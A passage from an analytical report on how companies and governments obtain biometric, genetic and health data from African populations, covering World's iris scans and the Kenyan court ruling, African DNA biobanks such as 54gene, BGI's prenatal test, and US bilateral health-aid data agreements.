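Guo and Renaldi (2022) investigated World's recruitment in an article for MIT Technology Review, interviewing more than 35 people in Indonesia, Kenya, Sudan, Ghana, Chile and Norway. They concluded that World's representatives used deceptive marketing, collected more personal data than the company acknowledged, and did not obtain meaningful informed consent.

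In Gunungguruh, a village in West Java, a furniture maker named Iyus Ruswandi queued at an Islamic primary school because his mother had heard that a technology company was giving out social assistance. Village officials handed out numbered tickets. The headmaster said a local administrator gave him 2,000 rupiah, about 14 US cents, for each person World scanned, and that he had to explain to people that this was not a government programme. World had no deal with the Indonesian state but still benefited from the authority of local officials.

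Contractors in Sudan drew about 20,000 sign-ups with an AirPods competition. In West Java, contractors scanned pupils at an Islamic secondary school that had approved a seminar on cryptocurrency. At least one pupil was 15, in breach of the company's terms. A metro guard in Chile ticked a box to accept terms in English, which he could not read. None of the people interviewed had learned that they were test users whose images would train the company's algorithms, or that they could ask for their data to be deleted.

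The pay structure encouraged operators to rush. Bryan Mtembei, a graduate in the Kenyan city of Nakuru, earned 50 shillings (44 cents) for each person he signed up and was told only to bring in more people and make more money. He estimated that about 40% of those he approached worried about sharing biometric data. Operators elsewhere told BuzzFeed News that the company took back their Orbs if they signed up fewer than 500 people a week for two weeks in a row.

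Blania admitted some "friction" but put it down to the company's youth. Tools for Humanity called the worst cases isolated incidents. It said that it gave its main operators a code of conduct, that it was moving away from paying per sign-up, and that all test users had given informed consent, which they could withdraw. It denied collecting the data to sell it or to spy on people, and said it used the data to develop algorithms that would reduce fraud and protect privacy.

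Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist, gave Guo and Renaldi a different explanation for the choice of places: strict data protection laws in Europe and the United States push companies to look for training data in developing countries. The list of countries alone doesn't show whether she is right. Of the 24 countries, 14 were developing ones, but most of the world's people live in such countries, so a representative global sample would include many of them. The contractors' behavior is stronger evidence against the company, because a need for Sudanese or Indonesian irises doesn't explain why so few people learned what the scan was for.

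### Kenya orders the scans destroyed

Kenya's data protection law requires organisations to register before they handle personal data and to assess the risks of processing that is likely to be dangerous. In March 2022, the Data Protection Commissioner discovered that Tools for Humanity was collecting sensitive data from Kenyans and sending it abroad. In its reply, the company described a first phase of the project as a "Field Test or Machine Learning Phase", according to the judgment in the case that followed, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), published by Kenya Law.

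The regulator was not very firm. In June 2022 it told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days, or until it gave a clear legal basis. On 14 September the company's lawyers wrote that it would go ahead anyway, and the certificate registering its German subsidiary is dated the following day. The US company got its own certificate in April 2023. Six weeks later the regulator ordered both companies to stop collecting data.

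World launched its token in July 2023. More than 350,000 people in Kenya registered within a week of the launch there, according to *Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, an analysis by CIPIT at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Fortune (2023) reported that 2.1 million people had registered worldwide by the end of July, which would make Kenya's share about a sixth, though CIPIT puts it at a quarter. Kenya suspended the project on 2 August, and the commissioner cancelled the companies' registrations in September.

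The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional rights organisation, and four other groups took the case to the High Court. In its defence, Tools for Humanity argued that participation was voluntary and informed, that nobody had exchanged ordinary money for data, and that it had submitted an impact assessment in June 2022 and later updated it. It also argued that the groups should have gone to the commissioner first.

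Justice Roselyne Aburili rejected these arguments on 5 May 2025. She found that the companies had processed sensitive data unlawfully, sent it abroad without complying with the law, and obtained consent that was not free, specific or informed. She barred them from collecting more without an adequate impact assessment or by using cryptocurrency to induce consent. She also gave them seven days to destroy the biometric data under the commissioner's supervision.

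More than eight months later, in a notice dated 20 January 2026, the commissioner's office confirmed that the company had deleted all biometric data collected from Kenyan citizens (quoted in Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*). The Katiba Institute's director, Nora Mbagathi, welcomed the deletion and said that companies treat Africans as "an extractable data source". Techweez (2026), a Kenyan technology site, argued in February that the state had been too slow and had mistaken a national security problem for a privacy dispute.

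World has continued its work outside that dispute. In September 2026 it released an open-source toolkit for identity checks on phones (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). The toolkit uses zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving a fact, such as being over 18, without revealing the data behind it.

### Is consent free when the payment is large?

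Critics have accused World both of paying people too little and of paying them too much. The two complaints mostly concern different users.

Most of the early test users got a voucher for a currency that did not yet exist. Some could take $20 in bitcoin until the company ended that option in autumn 2021. BuzzFeed News spoke to Kudzanayi, a truck driver who had needed the money and later texted, "You are thieves." He complained that he never received what he had been promised, and more generous terms would not have fixed that.

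By 2023 the tokens had monetary value. New users in Kenya were offered 25 of them, worth about 7,000 shillings ($45). A recruiter earning Mtembei's 2021 commission would have needed 140 sign-ups to make as much. An Orb agent told Quartz that fraudsters were taking tokens worth about $60 from people without crypto wallets and giving them $7 in cash.

Aburili thought the tokens might be an irresistible incentive, especially for vulnerable people who did not know their rights. The regulator added that operators earned money for each person they enrolled, so they had a reason to play down the scan's risks when explaining it.

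One objection to treating a large payment as a kind of coercion is that people take hard and risky jobs for money, and few would say that a good wage makes their agreement invalid. If generous payment voided consent, collectors could lawfully pay a Norwegian $45 for a scan but would have to offer a poor Kenyan less, or nothing. Sony also paid its participants, and asking for their faces for free would have been worse.

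The objection is a good argument against any rule based on the amount alone, but it doesn't justify World's consent form. The form asked for a single agreement to several purposes, including checking for duplicates, training AI models on iris images and training staff. Someone who wanted the tokens and accepted the duplicate check could not refuse the AI training. Kenyan regulations require separate consent for separate purposes, and the company could have complied by paying the same amount whichever boxes a person ticked. That would also have shown how many people were willing to supply training data when refusing did not reduce their payment.

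Under the same regulations, consent is also not free if a person loses out by withdrawing it. In some markets World released tokens in ten weekly instalments, so a user who changed their mind in the third week had a reason not to withdraw. The risk lasts much longer than the payments, because people cannot change their irises if the data is stolen, as they could a password.

Even if every volunteer consented freely, their consent would not cover people who refused. A face recogniser trained on volunteers in Kano should also get better at identifying their neighbours, including any who don't want street cameras to recognise them. This matters less for irises as long as people have to stand still and look into the Orb to be scanned.

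### What deletion achieves after training

A trained neural network runs on its numerical weights and no longer needs the images it was trained on. A company can therefore delete every iris photograph and keep a recogniser that works as well as before. Aburili's orders covered the biometric data that the Orb had collected but did not mention models trained on it.

In 2022, Tools for Humanity told BuzzFeed News that it would delete all its iris images once it had optimised its algorithms, but it gave no date. For the images from the field tests, the court may have only enforced that plan, after the training was over.

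It is unclear how many Kenyan images were used for training. According to Context's *What is Worldcoin and what does it mean for our privacy?*, a spokesperson was saying by the time of the public launch that the company promptly deleted Orb images unless the person signing up asked it to keep them. If so, images of many of the 350,000 Kenyans who registered in 2023 may never have been used to train a model, while images of those scanned in 2021 probably were. Neither of the 2022 investigations gives error rates by population, so it is also impossible to say how much the early scans improved the system.

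Deletion still matters because hackers cannot steal images that no longer exist, and the company cannot use them to train its next model or pass them to anyone else, which its consent form had allowed. When the project launched, Edward Snowden, the former US intelligence contractor, objected that deleting scans meant little if the company kept the codes derived from them, because these would still match any future scan of the same person. If the Kenyan deletion included the codes, World can no longer tell whether a Kenyan has signed up before, which would weaken its main product, proof that each user is unique.

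It is harder to check that no copies of the data remain, because the consent form let the company send data to the United States, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and Germany. A regulator in Nairobi would have to rely heavily on the company's own account.

Removing the images' influence on a trained model is harder still. The reliable method is to retrain the model from scratch without them, which takes time and money. Cheaper "unlearning" methods alter the existing weights, but an outsider would struggle to confirm that they had worked. Regulators can also order a company to delete the model. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete face recognition models it had built with users' photos.

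Removing one person's scans would hardly change a network trained on hundreds of thousands of people, but removing a whole country's could change it noticeably. Kenyans might bear much of the harm, because a recogniser retrained without their scans could make more mistakes on them than the one it replaced, unless the company collected new scans from them lawfully.

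## Genetic data: African DNA and its commercial partners

An iris scan mainly identifies one person, but DNA also carries information about that person's relatives. Researchers who combine thousands of samples can find which genes affect disease in a whole population. Drug companies will pay for such findings, and there is a lot left to discover in Africa, whose populations are the most genetically diverse in the world and among the least studied.

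### The gap in genetic studies

Researchers use genome-wide association studies (GWAS) to look for common genetic risks. They compare people at hundreds of thousands of markers, places in the genome where DNA often differs between people, and note which variants are more common in those with a given disease. According to *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS*, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of participants in mid-2025. The proportion of studies that relied mainly on Europeans had fallen by only 5% in more than 15 years, and the share of people of African ancestry had hardly changed in a decade.

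These studies supply the numbers for polygenic scores, which add up many small genetic effects to estimate a person's risk of a disease, or a trait such as height. A score's accuracy is usually measured by how much of the variation between people it predicts. *Polygenic risk score translation across diverse populations* reports a finding by Martin and colleagues that scores were on average 4.9 times less accurate in Africans than in Europeans, 2.5 times less accurate in East Asians and 1.7 times less accurate in South Asians. At the average ratio for Africans, a score that predicted 10% of the variation in Europeans would predict about 2% in Africans.

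Later work gives similar figures. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* found that scores for 52 traits kept on average 24% of their predictive power in people of African ancestry. *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* found that scores for substance use kept only 3.8%, which makes them close to useless for that group.

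### Why a score loses accuracy when it moves

A polygenic score is a very simple trained model:

Score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

Here x is the number of copies (0, 1 or 2) of a variant that a person carries at each of m markers, and β is the weight a GWAS estimated for that variant.

The markers usually don't cause the disease themselves, but people inherit DNA in blocks, so a harmless marker is often inherited with a harmful variant nearby. Geneticists call this correlation linkage disequilibrium. Each generation reshuffles the blocks a little. The small groups that left Africa carried only part of its genetic variety and tended to keep long blocks, while blocks in African populations are generally shorter. A marker that is a good proxy in Europeans may therefore be a poor one in Nigerians, as *Evidence standards for multi-ancestry polygenic prediction* explains.

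The loss is easy to calculate for a single marker. If a causal variant accounts for a share v of the variation in a trait, a marker correlated with it accounts for r² × v, where r² runs from 0 (no link) to 1 (the two always occur together). Suppose r² is 0.8 in Europeans and 0.2 in a Nigerian group. If v is the same in both, the marker accounts for a quarter as much of the variation in the Nigerian group as in Europeans.

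In practice v changes too, because a variant explains more when it is common. Its contribution is proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is its frequency. This is 0.5 at a frequency of 50% and 0.095 at 5%, about a fifth as much. A marker with both losses would keep about 5% of its value. Some variants that are common in Africa are rare in Europe, so a European study cannot estimate their effects well enough to include them in the score.

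Causal variants might also have different effects in different populations. *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes* describes a test of this in people with both African and European ancestors. The researchers sorted the segments of each person's genome by origin. European-trained weights worked about as well on these people's European segments as they did in people of wholly European ancestry, but much worse on their African segments. Because both kinds of segment were in the same people and shared the same environment, the researchers attributed the loss of accuracy to differences in blocks and frequencies.

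This suggests that more African data could help. In *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy*, blocks and frequencies explained 82% of the loss of accuracy in African ancestries, but only 34% in East Asian and 25% in South Asian ones. New data won't fix everything, though. *Three open questions in polygenic score portability* found that a person's genetic distance from the study sample only weakly predicted the score's accuracy for that person, and that socioeconomic measures predicted it about as well.

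The weights are aggregated data, so a team in Lagos could estimate them from Nigerian patients and publish them without releasing anyone's genome. Drug companies usually want individual-level data too, because finding a new drug target often means linking a rare variant to the medical history of the few people who carry it.

### The planned gene chip at the Sanger Institute

Laboratories usually read genetic markers with a genotyping chip, which cheaply checks a fixed list of them. A chip based on European genomes misses much African variation, so one based on African genomes would be useful to science and might also sell.

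In October 2019 The Times of London reported whistleblowers' allegations that the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genome centre near Cambridge, had used hundreds of African samples to develop commercial products without the donors' consent. Some of the samples came from indigenous communities such as the Nama of southern Africa. Stellenbosch University in South Africa, which had supplied some of the samples, had already demanded in March that Sanger stop any commercial activity and return the samples and data, according to TimesLIVE's *Stellenbosch University demands return of DNA samples* (2019).

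The Sanger Institute denied wrongdoing. It said that one person working there had proposed commercialisation, but that it had not pursued the proposal, had sold nothing and would receive no revenue from the research. It also cited two reviews. In the first, the barrister Thomas Kibling investigated whistleblowing complaints against the institute's director, Mike Stratton, and upheld none of them, including a claim of wrongful commercial exploitation of scientific work (Sanger Institute, *Result of independent investigation into whistleblowing allegations released*, 2018). In the second, intellectual property lawyers concluded that Sanger had not breached a contract or infringed anyone's intellectual property.

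Those findings make deliberate theft unlikely, but they do not fully answer the donors' complaints. Someone who gave blood for research into human history can object to a commercial plan even if no contract forbade it. But Sanger abandoned the plan before selling anything, so it did the donors much less harm than a product on the market would have done.

Stellenbosch's staff disagree about where the breach happened. In *Stakeholder perspectives on the ethico-legal dimensions of biobanking in South Africa*, Singh and Moodley (2021) write that the university shared samples with a US university under an agreement that allowed their transfer to Sanger for genome analysis. On this account, the breach happened when Sanger allegedly passed material to a third party that would make the chips.

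Malherbe, of Stellenbosch, and Harriman give a different account in their conference poster, *When Research Collaboration and Equitable Partnerships Go Wrong*. They write that the agreement barred any transfer to third parties without the university's written consent, that the samples moved to a second US university without that consent, and that they then went to Sanger without the required approvals. They blame the American partner for failing to enforce the terms when a researcher left. Such a failure was easier because South African law treats extracted DNA as human tissue and US law does not.

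According to the poster, Sanger approached Stellenbosch about sharing benefits only after the whistleblowers came forward. The university felt unable to negotiate because the donors had never agreed to commercial use. Money could not replace their consent, so a lawful deal would have required going back to ask them.

By 16 October 2019 Sanger had given a written assurance that the activities had stopped. Stellenbosch said that, to the best of its knowledge, all its remaining samples had been returned and the data was on its way (Research Professional News' *Stellenbosch in touch with communities involved in Sanger DNA study*). TimesLIVE reported at the same time that the university had received neither, so the return may have been under way or incomplete. Stellenbosch said it had told the communities what had happened, but there is no sign that donors received anything.

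H3Africa (Human Heredity and Health in Africa), a research programme funded by the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, sequenced 350 samples to make its own African chip. It chose only people whose consent carried no restrictions or at least did not rule out for-profit use, according to H3Africa's *Frequently asked questions*. It also used aggregated data from Sanger. Screening for consent in this way is fairly easy when a project needs only hundreds of genomes.

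### 54gene: a biobank as security for a loan

54gene, a Nigerian company that Abasi Ene-Obong co-founded in 2019, was supposed to avoid this kind of dispute because Africans would run it. It planned to collect DNA and health information from Nigerians and work with drug companies that lacked African data. Investors put in $45 million over three rounds, according to TechCabal's *After raising $45m in two years, 54gene is shutting down* (2023).

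The company told FairPlanet that it collected blood, tissue and saliva through more than 17 hospitals across Nigeria, with ethics committee approval and each participant's informed consent. By October 2022 it said it had collected more than 130,000 patient samples, a figure that appears in TechCabal's *Inside 54gene’s series of debacles*.

Far fewer of the samples became usable genetic data. According to a 2025 TechCabal article, 54gene sequenced the genomes of 100,000 Nigerians, but *Characterization of African Biospecimen Using High-Throughput SNP-Genotyping*, by Ebong, Anyika and colleagues, reports chip readings of about 40,000 people and whole genomes for 1,000. Several of these researchers had worked on the data, so their figures are more reliable than TechCabal's. A chip reads under a million places in a genome of about three billion letters.

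The team identified over 24 million variants and designed an African chip with more than 800,000 markers, which it used on 30,000 of the samples. These data could help build better risk scores, but Ebong and colleagues do not report whether any score predicted disease in Nigerians more accurately as a result.

54gene earned most of its revenue outside its genetic data business, including at least $20 million from COVID-19 testing. It then spent heavily on a diagnostics business that disappointed just as demand for tests collapsed. The company cut about 90% of its staff in 2022, Ene-Obong resigned that October, and it began to wind down in July 2023.

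In September 2022, when 54gene had almost run out of money, two of its investors, Adjuvant Capital and the Cathay AfricInvest Innovation Fund, offered it a loan secured on all its assets, including the biobank. The company accepted while Ene-Obong was still chief executive, according to TechCabal's *Nigerian court blocks sale of 54gene’s assets, as founder claims investor wrongdoing* (2025). If it defaulted, the lenders could take the samples that patients had given for research.

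The assets later put up for sale included the "biodata" of 100,000 Nigerians, priced at $3 million, or $30 a person. A Federal High Court in Lagos blocked the sale after Ene-Obong petitioned it in July 2025. He accuses the two investors of engineering the collapse and rejecting a $110 million rescue. Adjuvant declined to discuss the case but said it wanted the biobank to stay safe and available for Nigeria's benefit. Cathay AfricInvest did not respond.

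Ene-Obong's account deserves some caution, since he had tried to buy the company back and now runs Syndicate Bio, another genomics company. He argues in an interview with Bakare and Iroegbu (2026) in *Curated Conversations* that Nigeria must own its genomic future. The court had not ruled by August 2025, and it is unclear who controls the samples now or what condition they are in.

African ownership did not protect the donors from 54gene's creditors. Better consent forms alone would not have helped much, because a form usually binds the company that holds the samples, and the danger came from that company's failure. A stronger arrangement would put the samples in a trust or public institution and give the company only a licence to study them.

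### Together for CHANGE

Four drug companies (Regeneron, AstraZeneca, Novo Nordisk and Roche) took roughly this approach in the United States. In October 2023 they joined Meharry Medical College, a historically Black medical school in Nashville, to launch Together for CHANGE, which aims to build a genetic database of up to 500,000 people of African ancestry. Each company committed $20 million, according to Axios' *New effort aims to build an African ancestry biobank* (2023).

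The $80 million total comes to $160 per participant if the project reaches its target. That is a tight budget for recruitment and DNA analysis, especially as the initiative also aims to bring more people of African ancestry into science careers. Regeneron's *Together for CHANGE Genomics and Equity Initiative Launched* (2023) names a new nonprofit, the Diaspora Human Genomics Institute, as manager. Meharry Medical College's *T4C and DHGI* (2023) says a team from the college set up and leads the nonprofit. If a sponsor went bankrupt, its creditors should therefore have a much weaker claim on the database than 54gene's lenders had on theirs.

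Pesquisa FAPESP's *Partnership to sequence the genomes of 500,000 Africans* reports a plan to recruit academic partners in Africa who would have exclusive access to the data, and an ethics committee of Black community leaders and a religious leader. The four companies almost certainly get something for their $80 million, so "exclusive" may refer only to which universities can use the data. It is unclear how long the companies' own rights last or when outside researchers can apply. Meharry gives ten years as the length of the initiative, but a licence could be shorter or longer. A head start of a year or two would be a reasonable reward for funding the work, but indefinite exclusive access would leave other researchers, including many in Africa, about where they were before.

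Meharry has since opened enrolment through the GREAT Study, which it runs with the health technology company Vibrent Health. The initiative would have to enrol an average of 50,000 people a year to reach 500,000 in ten years, and it is unclear how many have joined. The published plans describe possible uses of the database, and there is no evidence yet that it has improved a test or a medicine.

The database may also serve some Africans better than others. Most African Americans trace much of their ancestry to West and Central Africa, so their genomes should improve risk scores for Nigerians more than for the Nama. Partners in Africa therefore matter for accuracy as well as fairness.

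### BGI's laboratories and its prenatal test

In other cases a company gets genetic data as a by-product of selling a medical service. BGI, a genomics group based in Shenzhen, sold or donated COVID-19 laboratories abroad, and said in 2021 that it had built 80 in 30 countries. It also sells NIFTY, a blood test that checks a fetus for conditions such as Down's syndrome, in at least 52 countries. More than 8 million women had taken it by 2021.

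Reuters reviewed more than 100 documents for an investigation that year, which Global News published as *Chinese gene company using prenatal tests to harvest data*. BGI confirmed that it stores leftover blood and genetic data from its prenatal test and reanalyses them for research. It had published at least a dozen joint studies of the test with the Chinese military since 2010. In one paper, BGI researchers went back over 1.93 million tests and found 542 women with signs that could indicate cancer. They contacted these women, who included customers in Spain and Slovenia, and Reuters found their genetic data in China's national gene bank.

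Reuters found no evidence that BGI had broken its privacy agreements or any regulations. Four women in Poland, Spain and Thailand had signed forms that allowed storage and research, but did not realise their data could end up in China. One of them, Emilia, said she would have chosen another test if she had known. NIFTY's privacy policy permits sharing when data is "directly relevant to national security or national defense security" in China.

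US officials described the pandemic laboratories as part of an effort to collect foreign genetic material, and a US commission on artificial intelligence warned that a vast and diverse bank of genomes could give China an economic and military advantage. These are inferences from BGI's capabilities, its ties to the state and a Chinese law that requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Reuters did not document a transfer of patients' DNA from a COVID-19 laboratory.

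BGI said its COVID-19 tests do not collect patient DNA. A nasal swab does pick up human cells, but the usual test detects only the virus's genetic material, so a laboratory would need a separate step to read the patient's genome. An inspector would have to check what happened to leftover swabs to verify BGI's claim. BGI could more plausibly obtain foreign DNA through its stated plan to convert the laboratories to reproductive health screening, which involves patients' genes.

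On its NIFTY prenatal test, BGI said that it obtains signed consent, cannot link samples to identifiable people, and destroys overseas women's samples and data within five years. It also said that Chinese authorities had never asked it for NIFTY data for security purposes and that it had never provided any, but outsiders cannot easily check these claims.

None of the foreign customers Reuters traced lived in Africa, so its investigation is weak evidence about African DNA. It is stronger evidence that data collected for medical tests can be useful in research. A prenatal test reads only about a tenth of the mother's genome, but BGI researchers used data from 141,000 tests to link genes to height, body fat and immune response in the Chinese population. A government that accepts a laboratory should ask who keeps the samples after the test.

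### What a fair return would include

The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 treaty under the Convention on Biological Diversity, contains the best-known international rules on sharing the benefits of genetic material. A company that wants to study a plant or microbe from a member country may need that country's prior informed consent, and must agree on terms for sharing the benefits. These can include royalties, fees, joint research, training and technology.

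The protocol does not cover human DNA because the convention's members excluded human genetic resources. A company that develops a drug from a Nigerian soil bacterium may owe Nigeria a share of the benefits, but if it uses Nigerian patients' DNA, it owes only what national law, contracts and consent forms require. The protocol can apply to disease-causing microbes, and the United States has sought specimens of these in its health aid agreements.

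Extending the same model to people would raise its own problems. De Vries (2012) doubted that governments should own their citizens' genomic samples, and noted that ethnic groups often live in several countries, so a researcher refused by one state may reach the same group in a neighbouring one. Genetic variants also differ in frequency between populations but are not unique to any of them. For these reasons, it is hard for one state to set a price on "its" DNA.

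H3Africa shared benefits in kind, by paying for research, laboratories and training at African institutions. The IFC, the World Bank's private investment arm, puts the programme's size at $176 million. These benefits don't depend on anyone inventing a drug, but they go mainly to scientists. Commercial use is harder for such a programme to handle, and H3Africa (2021) noted that the gene-chip allegations had reopened the argument about consent and benefit sharing.

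*Africa's genetic material is still being misused* (Moodley, 2020) describes a survey of 200 South African research participants in 2011 and 2012. Researchers regarded the samples as donations, but participants believed they owned them and wanted a share in any benefits. Almost half opposed broad consent, in which an ethics committee approves later uses on the donor's behalf, and preferred to be asked again. Moodley favours tiered consent, in which donors choose which uses they accept, so they could agree to medical research but refuse to have their samples used for a commercial chip.

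In 2019, Singh and Moodley interviewed 25 people involved in South African biobanking and found them generally unsure how to put benefit sharing into practice. One interviewee said that people who handle samples "just see it as colourless liquid".

Cash is the most obvious return for donors, but each payment would be small. Even if donors had received all of 54gene's asking price, each would have got $30, and no single genome is worth much without the others. Most donors would probably never receive any money from a royalty, because most drug projects fail and successful ones take many years. Companies can also fairly object that heavy obligations would send them back to European data, which is cheaper to get and already plentiful.

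A sensible deal would therefore provide some benefits early and make others depend on success. Early benefits could include local laboratory work, treatment for serious conditions found by the study, and risk scores tested on the donors' population. If a drug reaches the market, the company could pay a royalty to a health fund and sell the drug at a price that patients in the donors' country can afford. These later benefits cost the company nothing if the research fails, which weakens the objection that promising them would deter it.

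The price of the drug could matter more than the royalty. Ene-Obong points to PCSK9 inhibitors, cholesterol drugs whose development owed much to studies of people of African descent with naturally low cholesterol. The drugs work in people of any ancestry, so a Nigerian donor who cannot afford them has helped patients in richer countries and gained little.

Nigeria is trying a more public model. In October 2026 its National Institute for Cancer Research and Treatment announced a partnership with BioVana, a health data company whose co-founder Jumi Popoola worked with Ebong and colleagues on the 54gene samples. They plan to collect an initial 10,000 cancer samples through eight federal hospitals and 100,000 by 2028, according to *Nigeria Builds Cancer Biobank Network Across Eight Federal Hospitals* (2026). The public institute oversees the network and BioVana runs the technical side. If the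 contract also makes the institute the legal custodian of the samples, BioVana's creditors could not sell them.

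## United States health agreements: aid in return for access to health data

A company that wants African medical data has to pay for it or sell people a service. The US government had more to bargain with, because it had funded HIV treatment in Africa for more than two decades. In 2024 its HIV programme, PEPFAR, paid for 84% of Zambia's HIV response, as Cullinan (2026) reported in *US Finally Signs Health Deal With Zambia, But Still Pursues Minerals Agreement*.

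In 2025 the Trump administration dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), then the world's largest humanitarian donor, and ended 80% of global health awards, according to Public Citizen's *Trump's Bilateral Agreements Reshape Global Health Funding* (2026). On 18 September 2025 the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, presented a replacement called the America First Global Health Strategy. He called earlier programmes "inefficient and wasteful" and said aid would now directly benefit Americans.

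Under the strategy, the State Department negotiates separately with each government. American funding declines over time while the partner country's own health spending rises, and most of the agreements also give the US access to national health data. Thirty-four countries had signed by August 2026 and 36 by 8 October, including Bolivia, the Philippines, Tajikistan and much of Africa. In a press release carried by allAfrica, *U.S. and Zambia Sign Global Health Partnership* (2026), the State Department valued the agreements at $27.2 billion, of which the US would provide $16.1 billion and the partner governments the rest.

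### How an agreement is built

A full agreement has three parts. A memorandum of understanding sets the funding and targets for about five years. A data-sharing agreement covers access to health information systems, and a specimen-sharing agreement covers samples of dangerous pathogens. In the US template, the data and specimen agreements can run for 25 years.

In November 2025 Health Policy Watch's *Former DOGE Official Driving US Bilateral Health Agreements With African Countries* described a draft memorandum for Zambia. The draft set targets for HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, measles vaccination and the deaths of mothers and young children, with little detail on how to reach them. The section on outbreaks was much more specific: Zambia would have to detect an outbreak within seven days, tell the US within another day, and employ 1,723 field epidemiologists in 2026 at its own expense.

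The draft was only "a record of the intentions of the parties", without legal force. In practice, the US can enforce it by reducing or stopping the aid if a government withholds data. The US is not legally bound to pay, either. In *Protecting the Client in US Global Health Agreements*, Kenny (2026) agrees with the strategy's aim that countries should fund their own health services where they can, but compares many of the memoranda to contracts signed "under financial duress" with a provider that cannot credibly commit to the terms.

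Emily Bass, a writer on HIV policy, published the data sharing template that same month. More than 40 organisations then set out their objections in Public Citizen's *Letter to African Heads of State and Government* (2025). The template gives the US government or its contractors direct access to national health data warehouses, disease surveillance, laboratory and pharmacy systems, stocks of medical supplies, and electronic medical records. It refers to US law but not to the partner country's. If a government ends the agreement, it must still provide access for ten more years. A country that signed in 2026 and withdrew in 2028 would have to provide access until 2038, although the aid was meant to last only until 2030.

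The stated purpose of the access is to follow the memorandum's long-term results and to account to Congress for the money. That could justify a few years of access after the last payment, but it is hard to see why it would require 20.

Some governments won changes to the template. Human Rights Watch compared seven memoranda, and JURIST's *US to exchange health aid for access to surveillance data* summarises the differences. Mozambique, Rwanda and Liberia agreed to give auditors "any data", while Nigeria agreed to "regulated data access". Ethiopia's preamble reserves the right to protect personal data under its own laws.

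Few people can check these differences, because most of the texts are secret. On 13 March 2026 the State Department posted five memoranda online, then removed them within days. The memoranda with Rwanda and Liberia became public only through leaks. By August, the public could read eight of the 34 memoranda and only one data sharing agreement, according to a U.S. Senate letter (2026) signed by eight Democrats. The senators pointed out that federal law requires the department to publish its global health agreements.

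### What happens to pathogen samples

The department has been more open about specimen sharing. By October 2026 it had published agreements with at least nine African countries. ABC News' *Zambia will sign $3.6 billion health plan with US* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes these agreements, which require governments to send specimens and related data within five days of a request. The draft that Health Policy Watch saw was stricter because the five days began when a laboratory detected the pathogen, without a US request.

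The US can pass the material to up to ten American "non-government entities", which the agreements do not name, to develop tests and treatments. The supplying country has to pay for the resulting treatments and can get them only "subject to the availability of funds" and "behind the U.S. government's domestic need".

Most governments put their own citizens first in a pandemic, and African negotiators remember the consequences. South Africa shared its data on the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, but vaccine makers would not share their technology with local developers, according to Public Citizen and the other organisations. Jean Kaseya, head of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), warned in February 2026 that countries might have to hand over sensitive data and samples with no guarantee of fair access to the resulting products, Africanews reported.

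The agreements also affect negotiations among members of the World Health Organization (WHO) over a common system in which countries that share pathogens would receive some of the resulting vaccines, tests and know-how. Forty-seven African countries are negotiating as a bloc, and the US has opted out. Public Citizen argues that separate deals with the US weaken the bloc. The argument is convincing, because a drug company that can get samples through a bilateral agreement has less reason to accept the conditions of the common system.

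### Uganda: nine data systems for seven years

Uganda signed its agreement on 10 December 2025. The US will provide up to $1.7 billion over five years for HIV, malaria, tuberculosis, polio and health security, according to ProPublica's *Digital Colonialism* (2026), an investigation by Sharon Lerner and Anna Maria Barry-Jester. The payments shrink every year, and by 2030 Uganda will receive 45% less American health funding than it did when Donald Trump returned to office.

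Lerner and Barry-Jester also reviewed Uganda's previously unreported data sharing agreement. It gives the US direct, real-time access to nine national health data systems for seven years, two years longer than the funding lasts. These include the central repository for all of Uganda's health information and the systems for laboratory data, data collected by community health workers, and individuals' electronic medical records.

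Under its agreement, Uganda is to share only aggregated data, with all personally identifiable information removed, and the US should use it to deliver and audit health care. This is difficult to reconcile with access to a medical records system, which consists of individual records. Uganda could meet both terms by giving American officials accounts that show only totals, or by running their queries itself and sending back the results. An account that could open patient files would break the promise to share only aggregated data. In their letter, the senators asked the State Department which technical method each country uses. The method matters because a bulk export puts a copy of the data beyond Uganda's control, while a query can leave the records where they are.

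Totals can expose individuals too, especially when they are updated in real time. If a village clinic reports 23 people on HIV treatment on Tuesday and 24 on Wednesday, anyone who knows that only one new patient came on Wednesday learns that person's HIV status. The usual precautions are to hide small numbers and to release totals monthly or quarterly, but a live feed cannot be delayed this way.

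Privacy experts consulted by ProPublica said the agreements were vague and lacked the usual language limiting what data a partner can collect and how it can use it. It is also unclear exactly who would have access. The senators asked how long the US would keep the data, whether it would delete the data if an agreement ended, whom it would notify after a breach, and who would be liable for misuse. A complete data sharing agreement would normally answer these questions.

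Frank Ssekamwa, a Ugandan lawyer and digital rights expert, thought accepting the deal would expose Ugandans to exploitation, but said of refusing it, "If you don't take it, you're going to die." American aid had been saving an estimated 170,000 Ugandan lives a year, so his warning is not much of an exaggeration. A government could reasonably sign even if it disliked every clause about data.

Uganda's government consented on behalf of all Ugandans, and patients have no separate say over whether American officials can look at data drawn from their records. The government apparently also acted without parliament. *Africa pushes back on US health deals over data, power* (2026) reports that Peter Waiswa, a public health professor at Makerere University in Kampala, said in January that parliament had not seen the agreement.

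### The American case, and how much data it needs

The US has good reason to want better records of how its aid is used. In 2021 it emerged that pharmacies in Zambia were selling donated HIV drugs. In 2025 the US cut its aid to Zambia's health sector by $50 million a year over what it called "systemic theft". *US, Zambia sign $2.49B health financing pact* (Zimba, 2026) reports that in early October 2026 Zambia's government dismissed all 150 workers at the agency that distributes medicines.

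A donor that can compare deliveries, pharmacy stocks and the number of patients on treatment can spot missing drugs much sooner, which is a strong argument for access to supply and pharmacy systems. The argument for access to medical records is weaker. An auditor might need some patient files to check that a clinic has not invented patients, but could inspect a random sample during clinic visits, without a permanent login to the whole system.

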